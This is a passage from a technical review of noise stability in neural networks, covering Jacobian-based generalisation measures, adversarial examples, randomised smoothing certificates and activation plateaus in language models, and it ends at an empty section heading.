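The alignment with data suggests that a network may be less stable on unfamiliar inputs. Novak and colleagues tested this by training a 20-layer network on MNIST 128 times and averaging the results. They moved the input along closed paths and measured the Jacobian norm, the square root of the sum of all squared slopes. On paths through three training digits, the norm dropped markedly near each digit. On random paths far from the data, it stayed roughly constant. The norm was also lower between digits of the same class than between digits of different classes. The network is probably most stable near its training examples, which is a good reason to include held-out inputs in a noise test.

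For their main experiment, Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 networks with different sizes and training methods. Besides the 2,160 CIFAR-10 networks mentioned earlier, they plotted 2,097 with at least 99.9% training accuracy on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They compared each network's average Jacobian norm on test images with its generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. Because these networks made almost no training errors, the gap nearly equals the test error. The researchers call the relationship strong, but show it only in scatter plots, without a correlation coefficient.

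The networks' confidence may account for some of this relationship. Novak and colleagues measured the slopes of the softmax probabilities, which flatten near 0 and 1 much as sigmoid outputs do. A confident mistake therefore looks as stable as a confident correct answer, while uncertain outputs raise the average norm. Less accurate networks may produce uncertain outputs for more test images. Novak and colleagues report that slopes calculated before the softmax predicted test performance less well, which is consistent with this explanation.

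### Tests on thousands of networks

A measure can also correlate with test error because both depend on something else, such as the network's depth. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tried to control for this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They chose three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and dropout, which gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks for CIFAR-10. They trained them all to about the same training error. Repetitions and further tests on SVHN brought the total to more than 10,000 networks, which they used to compare over 40 measures.

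They scored each measure with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of networks. A pair is in the right order if the network with the higher value also has the larger generalisation gap, and τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A perfect measure scores 1, an uninformative one 0, and one that always ranks networks backwards −1. They also computed a second score, Ψ, by calculating τ within small groups of networks that differed in only one setting and averaging the results.

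| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Bound based on each layer's maximum stretch | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Path norm, calculated from the weights | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Random noise in the weights, two versions | 0.293 and 0.365 | 0.360 and 0.315 |
| Worst-case changes to the weights, two versions | 0.400 and 0.484 | 0.398 and 0.516 |
| Imaginary measure that responds only to depth | 0.362 | 0.11 |

The last row shows why plain correlation is misleading. A measure based only on the network's depth would score about as well on τ as random weight noise, but much lower on Ψ. Jiang and colleagues note that Novak and colleagues looked only at correlation in their large study.

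The bound in the first row multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector. It therefore assumes that every layer amplifies a disturbance as much as possible, which Arora and colleagues wanted to avoid assuming. It usually ranked networks backwards. The measures based on a network's actual response to changed weights did better, and the best of them put about three quarters of the pairs in the right order. However, when only the amount of dropout differed, three of the four weight-change measures ranked networks backwards on average. These tests concern changes to weights, so they are only indirect evidence about noise in the activations.

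Averages can hide failures of this kind. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures in 1.6 million comparisons, separated by experimental setting. Every measure had at least one setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. Some measures were fairly reliable in 90% of the settings on SVHN, but none was reliable across both SVHN and CIFAR-10.

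Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, more recently reached a similar conclusion. They trained ResNet-50, another image classifier, on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. With one training method, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell as they added training data. With another, it was around 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. Reducing the second method's learning rate brought the path norm back above 100,000, while the test error barely changed. A measure based on random weight noise was less sensitive to training details, but it gave nearly identical values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-10 is much harder to classify.

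Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, found that a network's sensitivity to input changes is related to variance, the part of the error that comes from differences between training runs. The other part is bias, the error that remains when the outputs of many runs are averaged. A network with a constant output, for instance, may have no variance but a large bias. Measuring sensitivity needs no labels, so it may help to compare networks on unlabelled data, but it can miss mistakes that every training run makes.

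Of these methods, the one in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (2021) is the most similar to the repeated noise check. It applies a perturbation at a chosen layer, increases it in regular steps, records the accuracy at each step, and uses the shape of the resulting curve to predict generalisation. This requires labels, and anyone with enough held-out examples could measure test accuracy directly, so the curve is more useful for comparing layers.

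### Noise stability in transformers

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keep an activation vector for each. Each layer, or block, uses attention to move information between tokens and a small network to process each token separately. The block adds its results to a running vector called the residual stream. Noise in this vector therefore persists unless a later block cancels it, but the noise can shrink relative to the vector as the vector grows.

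*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) defines noise stability differently from Arora and colleagues. The input X and the noise Z are independent standard Gaussians, and the noisy copy of X is Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²)Z, with ρ between 0 and 1. Shrinking X by the factor ρ gives Y the same variance as X. The noise stability of a function f is the average of f(X)f(Y), so the average squared change in output is twice the difference between the average of f(X)² and the stability.

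They work out the stability of a ReLU unit, which passes positive net inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. At ρ = 0.995, where the noise is about a tenth as strong as the input, their formula gives a typical relative change of 9.9% after the ReLU, compared with 10% before it, so the unit hardly damps small noise. If the activations in a ReLU network like VGG-19 resemble the Gaussian inputs in the formula, most of the damping would have to come from the alignment between weights and activations.

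Attention can amplify noise in a different way. With large random attention weights, each token takes its information from a single other token. Slight noise may change which one, and the layer's output for that token is then an unrelated vector. Haris and colleagues show that stability in this case equals a linear layer's stability multiplied by the probability that the source token stays the same. The result applies to a single simplified layer without a residual stream, and trained attention may behave differently.

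They also measured how strongly each of 256 input tokens influenced the output of three trained models, GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma-2B. Only 5 to 10 tokens each had at least a tenth of the total influence, so together they accounted for at least half. The first and last tokens were consistently the most influential. Adding equal noise to every token therefore mostly tests the model's response to a few of them, and perturbing one token at random will often miss those few.

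Penalising low noise stability reduced the training needed for generalisation by about 35% on algorithmic tasks, including a form of parity, and by about 75% on next-token prediction. These results are evidence that the penalty helps training, but they do not establish that the more stable of two finished models will be more accurate.

### Which layer a disturbance affects

Adding noise at different layers in turn and checking whether the answer changes shows where a model is vulnerable. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reports such an experiment with simulated hardware faults in language models. On a set of science questions, a Phi model scored between 81.26% and 82.21% with the fault in any of the first 29 blocks, and between 80.16% and 80.39% with it in one of the last three. The difference is only one or two percentage points, but accuracy was consistently lower when the fault was in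 the last three or four blocks of the models tested. This may be because later blocks damp an early fault, while a late fault has few blocks after it to do so.

The pattern depends on the kind of disturbance. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) describes changing a share of the weights in a 40-layer model, one layer at a time. The first five layers were again fairly robust, but damage to layers 8 to 20 produced the most errors of meaning. A lasting change to many weights affects every token the model processes, which may be why it disrupted the middle layers more than a single fault did.

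Recording the hidden activity as well reveals differences that don't appear in the output. Suppose typing errors change the outputs of two models by 2%. The relative change in the hidden layers never exceeds 5% in the first model, but it reaches 60% in the middle layers of the second before later layers reduce it. The second model depends on those later layers for its stability, so retraining them could make it unstable, a risk that the earlier output test would not reveal. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) makes the general point that a small output change may accompany a substantial shift in hidden activity.

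Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, compared five language models on text with typing errors, scanning errors and words replaced by others that sound the same. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, the disturbance spiked and later layers suppressed it. In Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B, it accumulated towards the last layers.

The layer with the largest change is not necessarily the one that causes a wrong answer. Researchers can look for the cause with activation patching, in which they copy activations from the clean run into the noisy run at one layer and check whether the correct answer returns. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) applies this to questions that a model answers correctly in their original wording but not when reworded. The failure is localised if patching a single layer often restores the answer, whereas the sensitivity is spread over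 many layers if it rarely does.

In the two models that passed their preliminary check of the patching method, Labiosa and colleagues found that patching tended to help least in the layers where activity diverged most, with correlations between −0.72 and −0.88. The early layers that patching identified were not good places for a repair. Small trainable modules inserted there did more damage to written solutions of mathematics problems than modules inserted elsewhere, probably because they disrupted later layers that still worked. The effect was much weaker on multiple-choice questions, where the model writes little and an error has less chance to build up.

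## Random noise compared with worst-case changes in image recognition

A layer can damp random noise because little of it lies along the directions the layer responds to. Someone who knows the network can put the whole change into those directions. The result is an adversarial example, an input changed deliberately to cause an error. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), the changed picture usually looks just like the original to a person, but the network mislabels it.

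Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a common way to find such a change. The slopes in the Jacobian show whether to raise or lower each pixel value to reduce the output for the correct class relative to another. The attacker adjusts the pixel values slightly in those directions, recalculates the slopes and repeats, shrinking the total change whenever it exceeds the permitted size.

### Why a small chosen change can do more than strong noise

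Suppose we add noise with standard deviation σ to each of a picture's n values. Each value adds about σ² to the squared length of the change, so the total length is about σ√n. But only the part of the change perpendicular to a flat decision boundary can carry the picture across it, and that part has a standard deviation of just σ. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the noise is about √n, or 388, times as long as its typical movement towards or away from the boundary.

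The table uses the earlier example of a flat boundary 0.23 away, which 1% of the noisy copies cross at σ = 0.1. Ford and colleagues give the lengths for the smaller picture.

| | 32 × 32 picture (CIFAR-10) | 224 × 224 picture |
|---|---|---|
| Number of values, n | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Typical length of the noise | 5.5 | 39 |
| Distance to the boundary | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Noise length divided by distance | 24 | 167 |
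| Chosen change per value, if all values count equally | 1.1 grey levels | 0.15 grey levels |

The noise typically changes each value by about 25 grey levels, where one level is 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The label still stays the same in 99% of noisy copies, because the effects of changing the different values mostly cancel out. A worst-case change moves every value in the harmful direction, so the effects add up. In the larger image, an attacker limited to whole grey levels could change the label by shifting about 15% of the values by one level each.

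### Random directions and curved boundaries

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, measured robustness to noise by choosing a random direction and finding how far an input must move along it before the label changes. If the boundary between labels is flat, this distance is about √n times the shortest distance to the boundary, where n is the number of input dimensions. They concluded that a network can tolerate strong random noise even on inputs very close to its boundary, and called this a "blessing of dimensionality".

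Robustness to purely random noise does not extend far beyond it. If an attacker can choose the worst combination of m random directions, the smallest harmful change is only about √(n/m) times the smallest possible one. With m at 1% of n, the factor is 10. Fawzi and colleagues demonstrated this by adding the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" to a photograph in many positions and sizes. The lettering was too faint to see, but the network labelled the result a pineapple.

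These estimates can fail if the boundary is curved. Noise strong enough to reach the boundary also moves the image about √n × d sideways. Over a sideways distance s, a boundary with radius of curvature R bends by about s²/2R, which here is nd²/2R. The boundary is flat enough if this bend is small compared with d. The theorem in *Robustness of classifiers* requires R to be at least 5nd, which limits the bend to a tenth of d. For a 224 × 224 picture, R must be more than 750,000 times the distance to the boundary. With m directions to choose from, the minimum R is m times smaller. The condition applies to the boundary between each pair of classes separately, so the corners where the regions of three classes meet do not matter.

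Fawzi and colleagues tested four combinations of network and data, including VGG-19 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The average distances were 0% to 10% above the √(n/m) prediction. But these tests only covered values of m from n down to 1% of n, and a rough estimate of the curvature met the theorem's condition when m was about 0.1% of n. A single random direction is a much more demanding case, which the paper illustrates with one picture of a cauliflower. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) later extended the theory to Gaussian noise and reported accurate predictions for deep image classifiers.

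### Estimating the distance to the nearest error

Ford and colleagues used almost the same geometry to reach the less comforting conclusion that adversarial examples are unsurprising and will persist as long as networks make mistakes in Gaussian noise. Image classifiers do make such mistakes, and if the boundary is nearly flat, even a low error rate implies that an error lies close to the clean picture. The two papers agree about the mathematics, but Fawzi and colleagues emphasise how much noise a network can withstand given the distance to its boundary, while Ford and colleagues emphasise how short that distance must be given the errors.

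To test the link, Ford and colleagues found, for each test picture, the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies. They then used PGD to search for the nearest error. If the decision boundary were flat, the distance to that error would be 2.33 times the noise level. The distances were close to this prediction for most pictures from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, both in ordinary networks and in networks trained on noisy copies. They differed most from it in a network with adversarial training, which means finding adversarial examples during training and adding them to the training data. That network's nearest errors were farther away than predicted.

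The formula can also miss a nearer error in another class. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture as a miniature poodle. A flat boundary between the two classes would be 0.246 away, and PGD found a poodle error at 0.189. When the search allowed any wrong class, it found an image labelled as an indri, a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

A theorem from Ford and colleagues covers the noisy copies, whatever the shape of the boundary. If the network misclassifies a share μ of the copies, and μ is less than half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With 1% errors at σ = 0.1, at least half of the copies are within 0.23 of an error, and a flat boundary puts errors as far away as the theorem allows. The theorem does not apply to the clean picture, because a network could in principle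 be correct everywhere near it and make all its errors farther out, where the noisy copies lie. In experiments, networks rarely do this, but an MNIST network with adversarial training was an exception. It resisted small worst-case changes better than an ordinary network, but classified only 78.2% of pictures correctly at σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. It had apparently learned to turn each pixel into black or white, which removes small changes but not noise strong enough to push a pixel across the threshold.

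These results suggest several ways to use a noise test.

- Raise σ until about 1% of the copies change label, and take 2.33σ as a rough estimate of the distance to the nearest error. Then search for a closer one with PGD.
- Use held-out pictures. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its noisy training pictures correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test pictures. A noise test on training examples alone would have made it look almost perfect.
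- Use noise to check claims of robustness. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, that had only stopped PGD from finding errors without removing them. None of these defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so this simple test would have raised doubts about them.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence. Ford and colleagues calculate that a flat boundary is more than 5 away only if the error rate is below 10⁻¹⁵ even at σ = 0.6. Nobody can run enough noisy copies to measure a rate that low, and changes of length 5 are still almost invisible in an ImageNet picture.

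### Training on one distortion and testing on another

A network may also pass a noise test because it has learned to cope with that particular noise. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people and networks on twelve kinds of distortion, including noise, blur, low contrast and rotation. Observers saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern to limit further visual processing, and then chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. Most experiments had five or six observers, but the experiments together produced 82,880 trials.

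Three standard networks trained on undistorted photographs were about as accurate as people when only the colours changed. People were more accurate under every other distortion, by a small margin for low contrast and a larger one for noise, blur and rotation. The networks' errors also became skewed toward particular labels. In strong uniform noise, which adds a random number from a fixed range to each pixel, ResNet-152 labelled almost every picture a bottle. A flip rate does not show this skew, so recording the labels given to the noisy copies is also useful.

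Geirhos and colleagues then trained new networks on distorted pictures. Each network beat the human observers by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa. Training on many distortions at once did not solve the problem. When they left one of the two kinds of noise out of the training, accuracy on it was only 11% to 14%. Chance was 6.25%, and a network trained on the missing noise scored above 70%. They had no human results for salt-and-pepper noise, but informal comparisons suggested that people would find both kinds about equally difficult.

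Training on one kind of noise can transfer much better than this. Ford and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on other distortions and averaged the accuracy over five strengths. These included impulse noise, which is a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, and shot noise, which resembles the grain of a photograph taken in poor light.

| Training | Shot noise | Impulse noise | Fog | Low contrast |
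|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59% | 53% | 90% | 92% |
| Adversarial | 83% | 69% | 73% | 77% |
| Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.1 | 92% | 82% | 72% | 59% |
| Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.4 | 85% | 85% | 52% | 42% |

Training with Gaussian noise greatly improved accuracy on impulse noise, though the experiments of Geirhos and colleagues suggest it would not. Their uniform-noise pictures were also grey and had only 30% of the original contrast, which may have made the two kinds of noise differ more. Both sets of results show that a network can improve on one distortion and get worse on another. Here, the networks that were most accurate on noisy images were the least accurate on images with fog or low contrast.

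The file format can affect the results of a test with noisy pictures. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network that had been trained on noisy pictures. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, it classified 57% of pictures correctly when they added the noise in memory, but 10% when they used the published version of the same noisy pictures, saved as JPEG files. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

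### Distortion tests in 2025 and 2026

ImageNet-C, the standard collection of distorted photographs, uses 19 distortions at five strengths, according to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Newer models still have trouble with it. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that Gaussian noise visibly reduces the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, from strength 3 upwards, and that shot noise does so from strength 4. SwordBench leaves out strength 5 because the distortion often hides the object, so we can no longer assume that a noisy copy should keep its label.

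Much of the recent work concerns vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark with 14 distortions in which robustness and accuracy were only weakly correlated, so a model's score on clean pictures is a poor guide to how well it handles distorted ones. It also describes a study of CLIP in which the hidden-activity vectors moved closer together as distortion increased, both within and between classes. In a plot, each class would form a tighter cluster, which a viewer could mistake for stability even though the classes were becoming harder to separate.

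*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that moderate distortion can even raise a model's accuracy. Average accuracy may therefore barely change even when many individual answers switch from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The paper's benchmark selects pictures on which distortion alters a model's behaviour, and measures uncertainty and confidence as well as correctness.

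Researchers do not yet agree on why networks react so differently from people. A popular explanation is that networks rely on texture while people rely on shape. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) says that texture does play a key role, but cites large evaluations in which several assumptions based on such biases did not hold.

### How many noisy copies to make

A noise test on a single input estimates the agreement rate, which is one minus the flip rate. If the true agreement rate is p, all 100 of 100 copies will agree with probability p¹⁰⁰. Setting p¹⁰⁰ equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.97, so if all 100 agree, the true agreement rate is above about 97% and the flip rate is below about 3%, at 95% confidence. If one of the 100 copies had changed label, the upper limit on the flip rate would be 4.7%.

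Showing that the flip rate is below f requires about 3/f copies with no flips, which is 300 copies for a limit of 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%. In a CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained and tested with noise of σ = 0.1, about 40% of test pictures had an error rate of at least 0.1%. For a picture at exactly that rate, 100 copies would show no error nine times out of ten.

The same limits apply to Duch's test of satellite pixels with 100 copies per example. Each limit is 95% reliable only on its own, so with five inputs, the chance that at least one limit is wrong can be as high as 23%.

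### A majority vote with a guarantee

Cohen and colleagues used noisy copies to build a more robust classifier, a method they call randomised smoothing. The new classifier gives an input the label that the original network would most often give to noisy copies of that input. They certify an input in four steps.

1. Run 100 noisy copies through the network and take the most common label as the candidate.
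2. Run 100,000 new copies and count how many receive that label. Using new copies avoids a bias towards a label that was common in the first batch by luck.
3. Calculate p, a lower limit on the label's true share of the vote, at 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Any change to the input shorter than the radius leaves the majority label the same. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.97, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.88 and the radius is about 0.94.

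The formula comes from the case of a network with a flat boundary. If a share p of the copies falls on the same side as the input, the input lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the boundary. Moving the input a distance r straight towards the boundary lowers the share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Cohen and colleagues prove that a flat boundary is the worst case. For any other network with the same p, moving the input a distance r lowers the share by no more than this. The guarantee therefore holds for any network and does not require knowing its weights.

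The guarantee covers the voting classifier, not the original network. Suppose the network is wrong only in a tiny region 0.001 away from a picture. Hardly any noisy copies land there, so the vote is nearly unanimous and the certified radius is large, but the original network still fails under a change of 0.001. If all 100 noisy copies get the same label at σ = 0.5, the voting classifier keeps that label for every change up to about 0.94, at 95% confidence. The same count supports that distance for the original network only if the network's decision boundary is flat.

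The certified label can also be wrong. The narrow parity network described earlier classified both even inputs correctly but misclassified 71% of their noisy copies at σ = 0.1. A vote over such copies would therefore give both inputs the wrong label and certify that label within a radius of about 0.055 around each input.

The radius grows slowly with the number of noisy copies, even if the network gives them all the same label. The table shows the largest possible radius at σ = 0.5.

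| Copies, all in agreement | Radius at 95% confidence | Radius at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.37 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.72 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 2.01 | 1.91 |

Getting a label without a radius is much faster. On ImageNet, a vote among 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, while certifying a picture took 110 seconds. The classifier abstained on 12% of pictures when it used 100 copies, compared with 1% when it used 10,000.

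### Certified accuracy on ImageNet and since

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test pictures that the voting classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least that large. On 500 ImageNet pictures, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3. Within a radius of 1, an attacker can change one value by 255 grey levels, or 1,000 values by 8 each. That radius does not cover rotation or fog, which usually change a picture by much more.

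Larger radii need stronger noise, which also hides the object. The voting classifier's accuracy, ignoring the radius, fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1. The paper lists σ = 0.5 as the best noise level for radius 2, but its formula gives a radius of at most 1.91 at that level with 100,000 copies, so the correct noise level is probably σ = 1.

A network trained only on clean pictures usually does badly on copies this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy pictures. A later approach leaves the classifier unchanged and first passes each copy through a denoiser. The denoiser is often a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) does this with a ready-made ImageNet classifier that is 88.6% accurate on clean pictures. With a denoiser, the certificate covers the vote of the denoiser and classifier together,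 so it is even less informative about the classifier alone.

Denoisers introduce their own errors. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) added noise to 3,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and then denoised them. The stronger the noise, the farther the results were from the originals. The researchers then trained the classifier on the noise patterns whose denoised pictures confused it most. They claim the best certified accuracy so far on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for the straight-line distance used here.

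Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, instead choose a separate noise level σ for each input, because no single σ works well for both small and large radii. An attacker could otherwise change the input just enough to alter the chosen σ, so a second voting classifier selects σ and certifies a radius within which that choice stays the same. The final guarantee uses the smaller of this radius and the one certified for the image's label. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1 rose by 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% compared with earlier methods that adapt σ to the input. These are relative gains, so a 20% improvement on an accuracy of 50% would give 60%. The method takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

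Some newer figures are much higher but use a different distance. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 81.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 3, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. Its radius limits the sum of the absolute changes to the input values. Every change within that limit has a straight-line length of at most 3, but many changes of that length exceed the limit, so the guarantee is weaker than one for a straight-line radius of 3. The method also passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network, so its figures depend on the accuracy of that approximation.

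*LipNeXt* (2026) describes two drawbacks of smoothing as serious for security. A certificate has a small chance of being wrong, typically kept below 0.1%, and each one requires thousands or tens of thousands of runs of the network. *LipNeXt* avoids both by limiting how much the network's output can change for a given change in the input. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues wrote that smoothing was the only certified defence feasible on full-size ImageNet pictures, but *LipNeXt* has since extended the alternative to models with billions of parameters. Its guarantee applies to the network itself and requires no random copies, but the limit must be built into the network from the start, so the method cannot certify an ordinary network after training.

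## Flat regions around the activations of language models

Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for text, because a word can't change slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. To make small, graded changes, researchers instead disturb the residual stream, the vector that each block of the model updates. They have found that later blocks often hardly respond to even quite large changes, up to a point where the output changes abruptly. They call the range of changes before that point an activation plateau.

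### Patching in a changed vector

The experiments mostly follow the same steps.

1. Run the model on a short text and record the residual-stream vector of the last token after an early block. This is the base vector.
2. Calculate a changed version of the base vector.
3. Run the same text again, but patch in the changed vector at that block. The vectors of the earlier tokens stay as they were.
4. Let the remaining blocks run and measure how far the output has moved.
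5. Repeat with larger changes and plot the movement of the output against the size of the change.

There are three common ways to change the vector in step 2.

- Adding a step moves the base vector a in a straight line, to a + αd, where d is a direction of length 1 and α is the size of the step.
- Rotation turns the vector by an angle α without changing its length ‖a‖. The result is cos α × a + sin α × ‖a‖ × u, where u has length 1 and is perpendicular to a.
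- Interpolation moves from the vector A of one text towards the vector B of another, to A + α(B − A), with α between 0 and 1.

Interpolating along a straight line also changes the vector's length. For example, the midpoint between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is 29% shorter than either. Rotating the vector keeps its length fixed, so any effect must come from the change in direction.

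The simplest measure of the response is the distance between the changed and unchanged vectors at a late layer. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token predictions in the normal and patched runs. It is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all possible tokens, where P and Q are a token's probabilities in the normal and patched runs, respectively.

KL divergence can make a curve look flat when the network has no plateau. Suppose a model gives two words a probability of 50% each. Raising the net input of one word by 0.1 produces a divergence of 0.0012, while raising it by 1 produces a divergence of 0.12, so a tenfold larger change has about a hundredfold larger effect. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) saw this in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They disturbed the vector after the last block, where no later block could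 produce a plateau, and still got a step-like curve. When the response is measured as a distance, a linear mapping gives a straight line, so distance is the better measure for finding plateaus.

### A plateau in GPT-2 small

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested GPT-2 small, which has 12 blocks. Heimersheim, who ran the experiments, took web texts of ten tokens and rotated the last token's vector after the first block. The KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached 40°. When he repeated the test with artificial base vectors, drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the divergence started to rise immediately.

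A 40° rotation is a large disturbance because it moves a vector by 68% of its length, whereas the noise in the VGG-19 experiment described earlier had 10% of the signal's length. Giglemiani and colleagues report that these vectors are typically about 56 units long, so the rotation moves them about 38 units. Two vectors from different texts are typically 40 to 50 units apart. A vector can therefore move almost that far in a random direction with little effect on the predictions.

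The KL divergence may exaggerate how flat the plateau is, but it can't easily explain why real and artificial base vectors behave so differently, since Heimersheim used it for both. Giglemiani and colleagues repeated the comparison using distances instead and again found that real vectors had the widest plateaus. However, their curves began with a sloping straight line rather than a flat one, so the output does respond to small changes on a plateau, but at a lower rate than it does farther out.

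Heimersheim presented the work as an interim report and warned that the result might only mean that GPT-2 behaves strangely on vectors unlike those it normally produces.

### From "was very" to "was in"

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) interpolated between pairs of prompts. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". The model's most likely next word was "quiet" for the first prompt and "a" for the second.

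They recorded the last token's vector after the first block of Qwen2-0.5B for each of the two prompts, then patched 50 evenly spaced mixtures of the two vectors into the run on the first prompt. Because the prompts differ only in their last token, patching in the second vector unchanged gives the same output as running the second prompt. As the mixture shifted from the first vector to the second, the output stayed close to that of the first prompt, then jumped and stayed close to that of the second. The model's preference for "a" over "quiet" followed a similar curve, so the jump corresponds to a change in the prediction.

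The curve looks like that of the steep sigmoid unit discussed earlier, with two flat ends and a narrow transition. A narrower transition does not by itself mean that the boundary is farther from the known inputs.

For similar prompts, such as "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same sentence ending in "dust", the change was nearly linear. Janiak and colleagues conclude that similar prompts probably share a stable region, within which the output changes little, while dissimilar prompts lie in different regions. A straight line is weak evidence for this on its own, because a network without any stable regions would also produce one. They divided every distance by the distance between the two end points, so the line doesn't show whether the total change was small.

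They then tested Qwen2 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and OLMo models of 1 and 7 billion on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. They measured the sharpness of the jump by the steepest slope of each curve, which is 1 for a straight line. The jump was sharper in larger models. The earlier tokens in these pairs also differ, so the interpolation ends at the last vector of one passage in the context of the other, a combination that may never occur in ordinary use.

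In untrained models with random weights, the curves were nearly straight, so the transformer's design alone does not produce plateaus. The curves became sharper during training, and this sharpening levelled off sooner in the smaller OLMo model than in the larger one. Janiak and colleagues also coloured each point on a plane through three prompts' vectors according to which prompt's output it resembled. In the untrained OLMo-7B, the colours blended smoothly. After training on 2,750 billion tokens, they formed solid patches with narrow borders.

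A median curve can become steeper because individual boundaries sharpen or because more pairs of prompts lie on opposite sides of a boundary. The coloured slices suggest that boundaries sharpen, and a few may show regions splitting during training, but there are too few slices to tell how much each effect contributes.

Stable regions are much larger than the pieces that individual units divide the space into. Many units in these models behave roughly like switches. Between two prompts, hundreds or thousands of them changed sign in the last layer alone, while the output usually jumped only once. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

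### Where the flatness comes from

A transformer block could produce a plateau through attention or its feedforward network, which processes each token separately. Attention is a plausible source because its softmax levels off when one token's score is far above or below the others.

Experiments on GPT-2 Large suggest that the plateaus come from the feedforward networks instead. The experimenter interpolates between two prompts while freezing one component of every block at its average output. Freezing attention changes the curve only slightly, whereas freezing the feedforward networks removes the plateaus. The feedforward networks' Jacobians are also largest near the jump. A version of the model without layer normalisation, a step that rescales each vector, has nearly the same plateaus. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues,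 2026) also attributes the effect mainly to feedforward layers.

Plateaus become more pronounced as more blocks lie between the disturbance and the measurement. A simple example shows how a slight curve in each block can add up to a steep transition. Suppose a vector lies a fraction x of the way from prompt A to prompt B, and each block moves it to the fraction 3x² − 2x³. A vector that starts at 40% moves to 35% after one block, 28% after two and 3% after five. At the midpoint, the curve for one block is only 1.5 times as steep as a straight line, but the curve for five blocks is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times as steep.

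*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) also followed a disturbance directly from block to block, by adding a vector to the residual stream and comparing the stream with that of an undisturbed run. The angle between the two streams shrank over later layers, which could happen simply because the stream's vectors grow longer, as with the layer-wise damping in image networks. But the disturbance's component along the added direction also decayed roughly exponentially, which growth alone cannot explain. The later blocks must have cancelled that component, although part of the disturbance may have survived in other directions.

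### Superposition and sensitive directions

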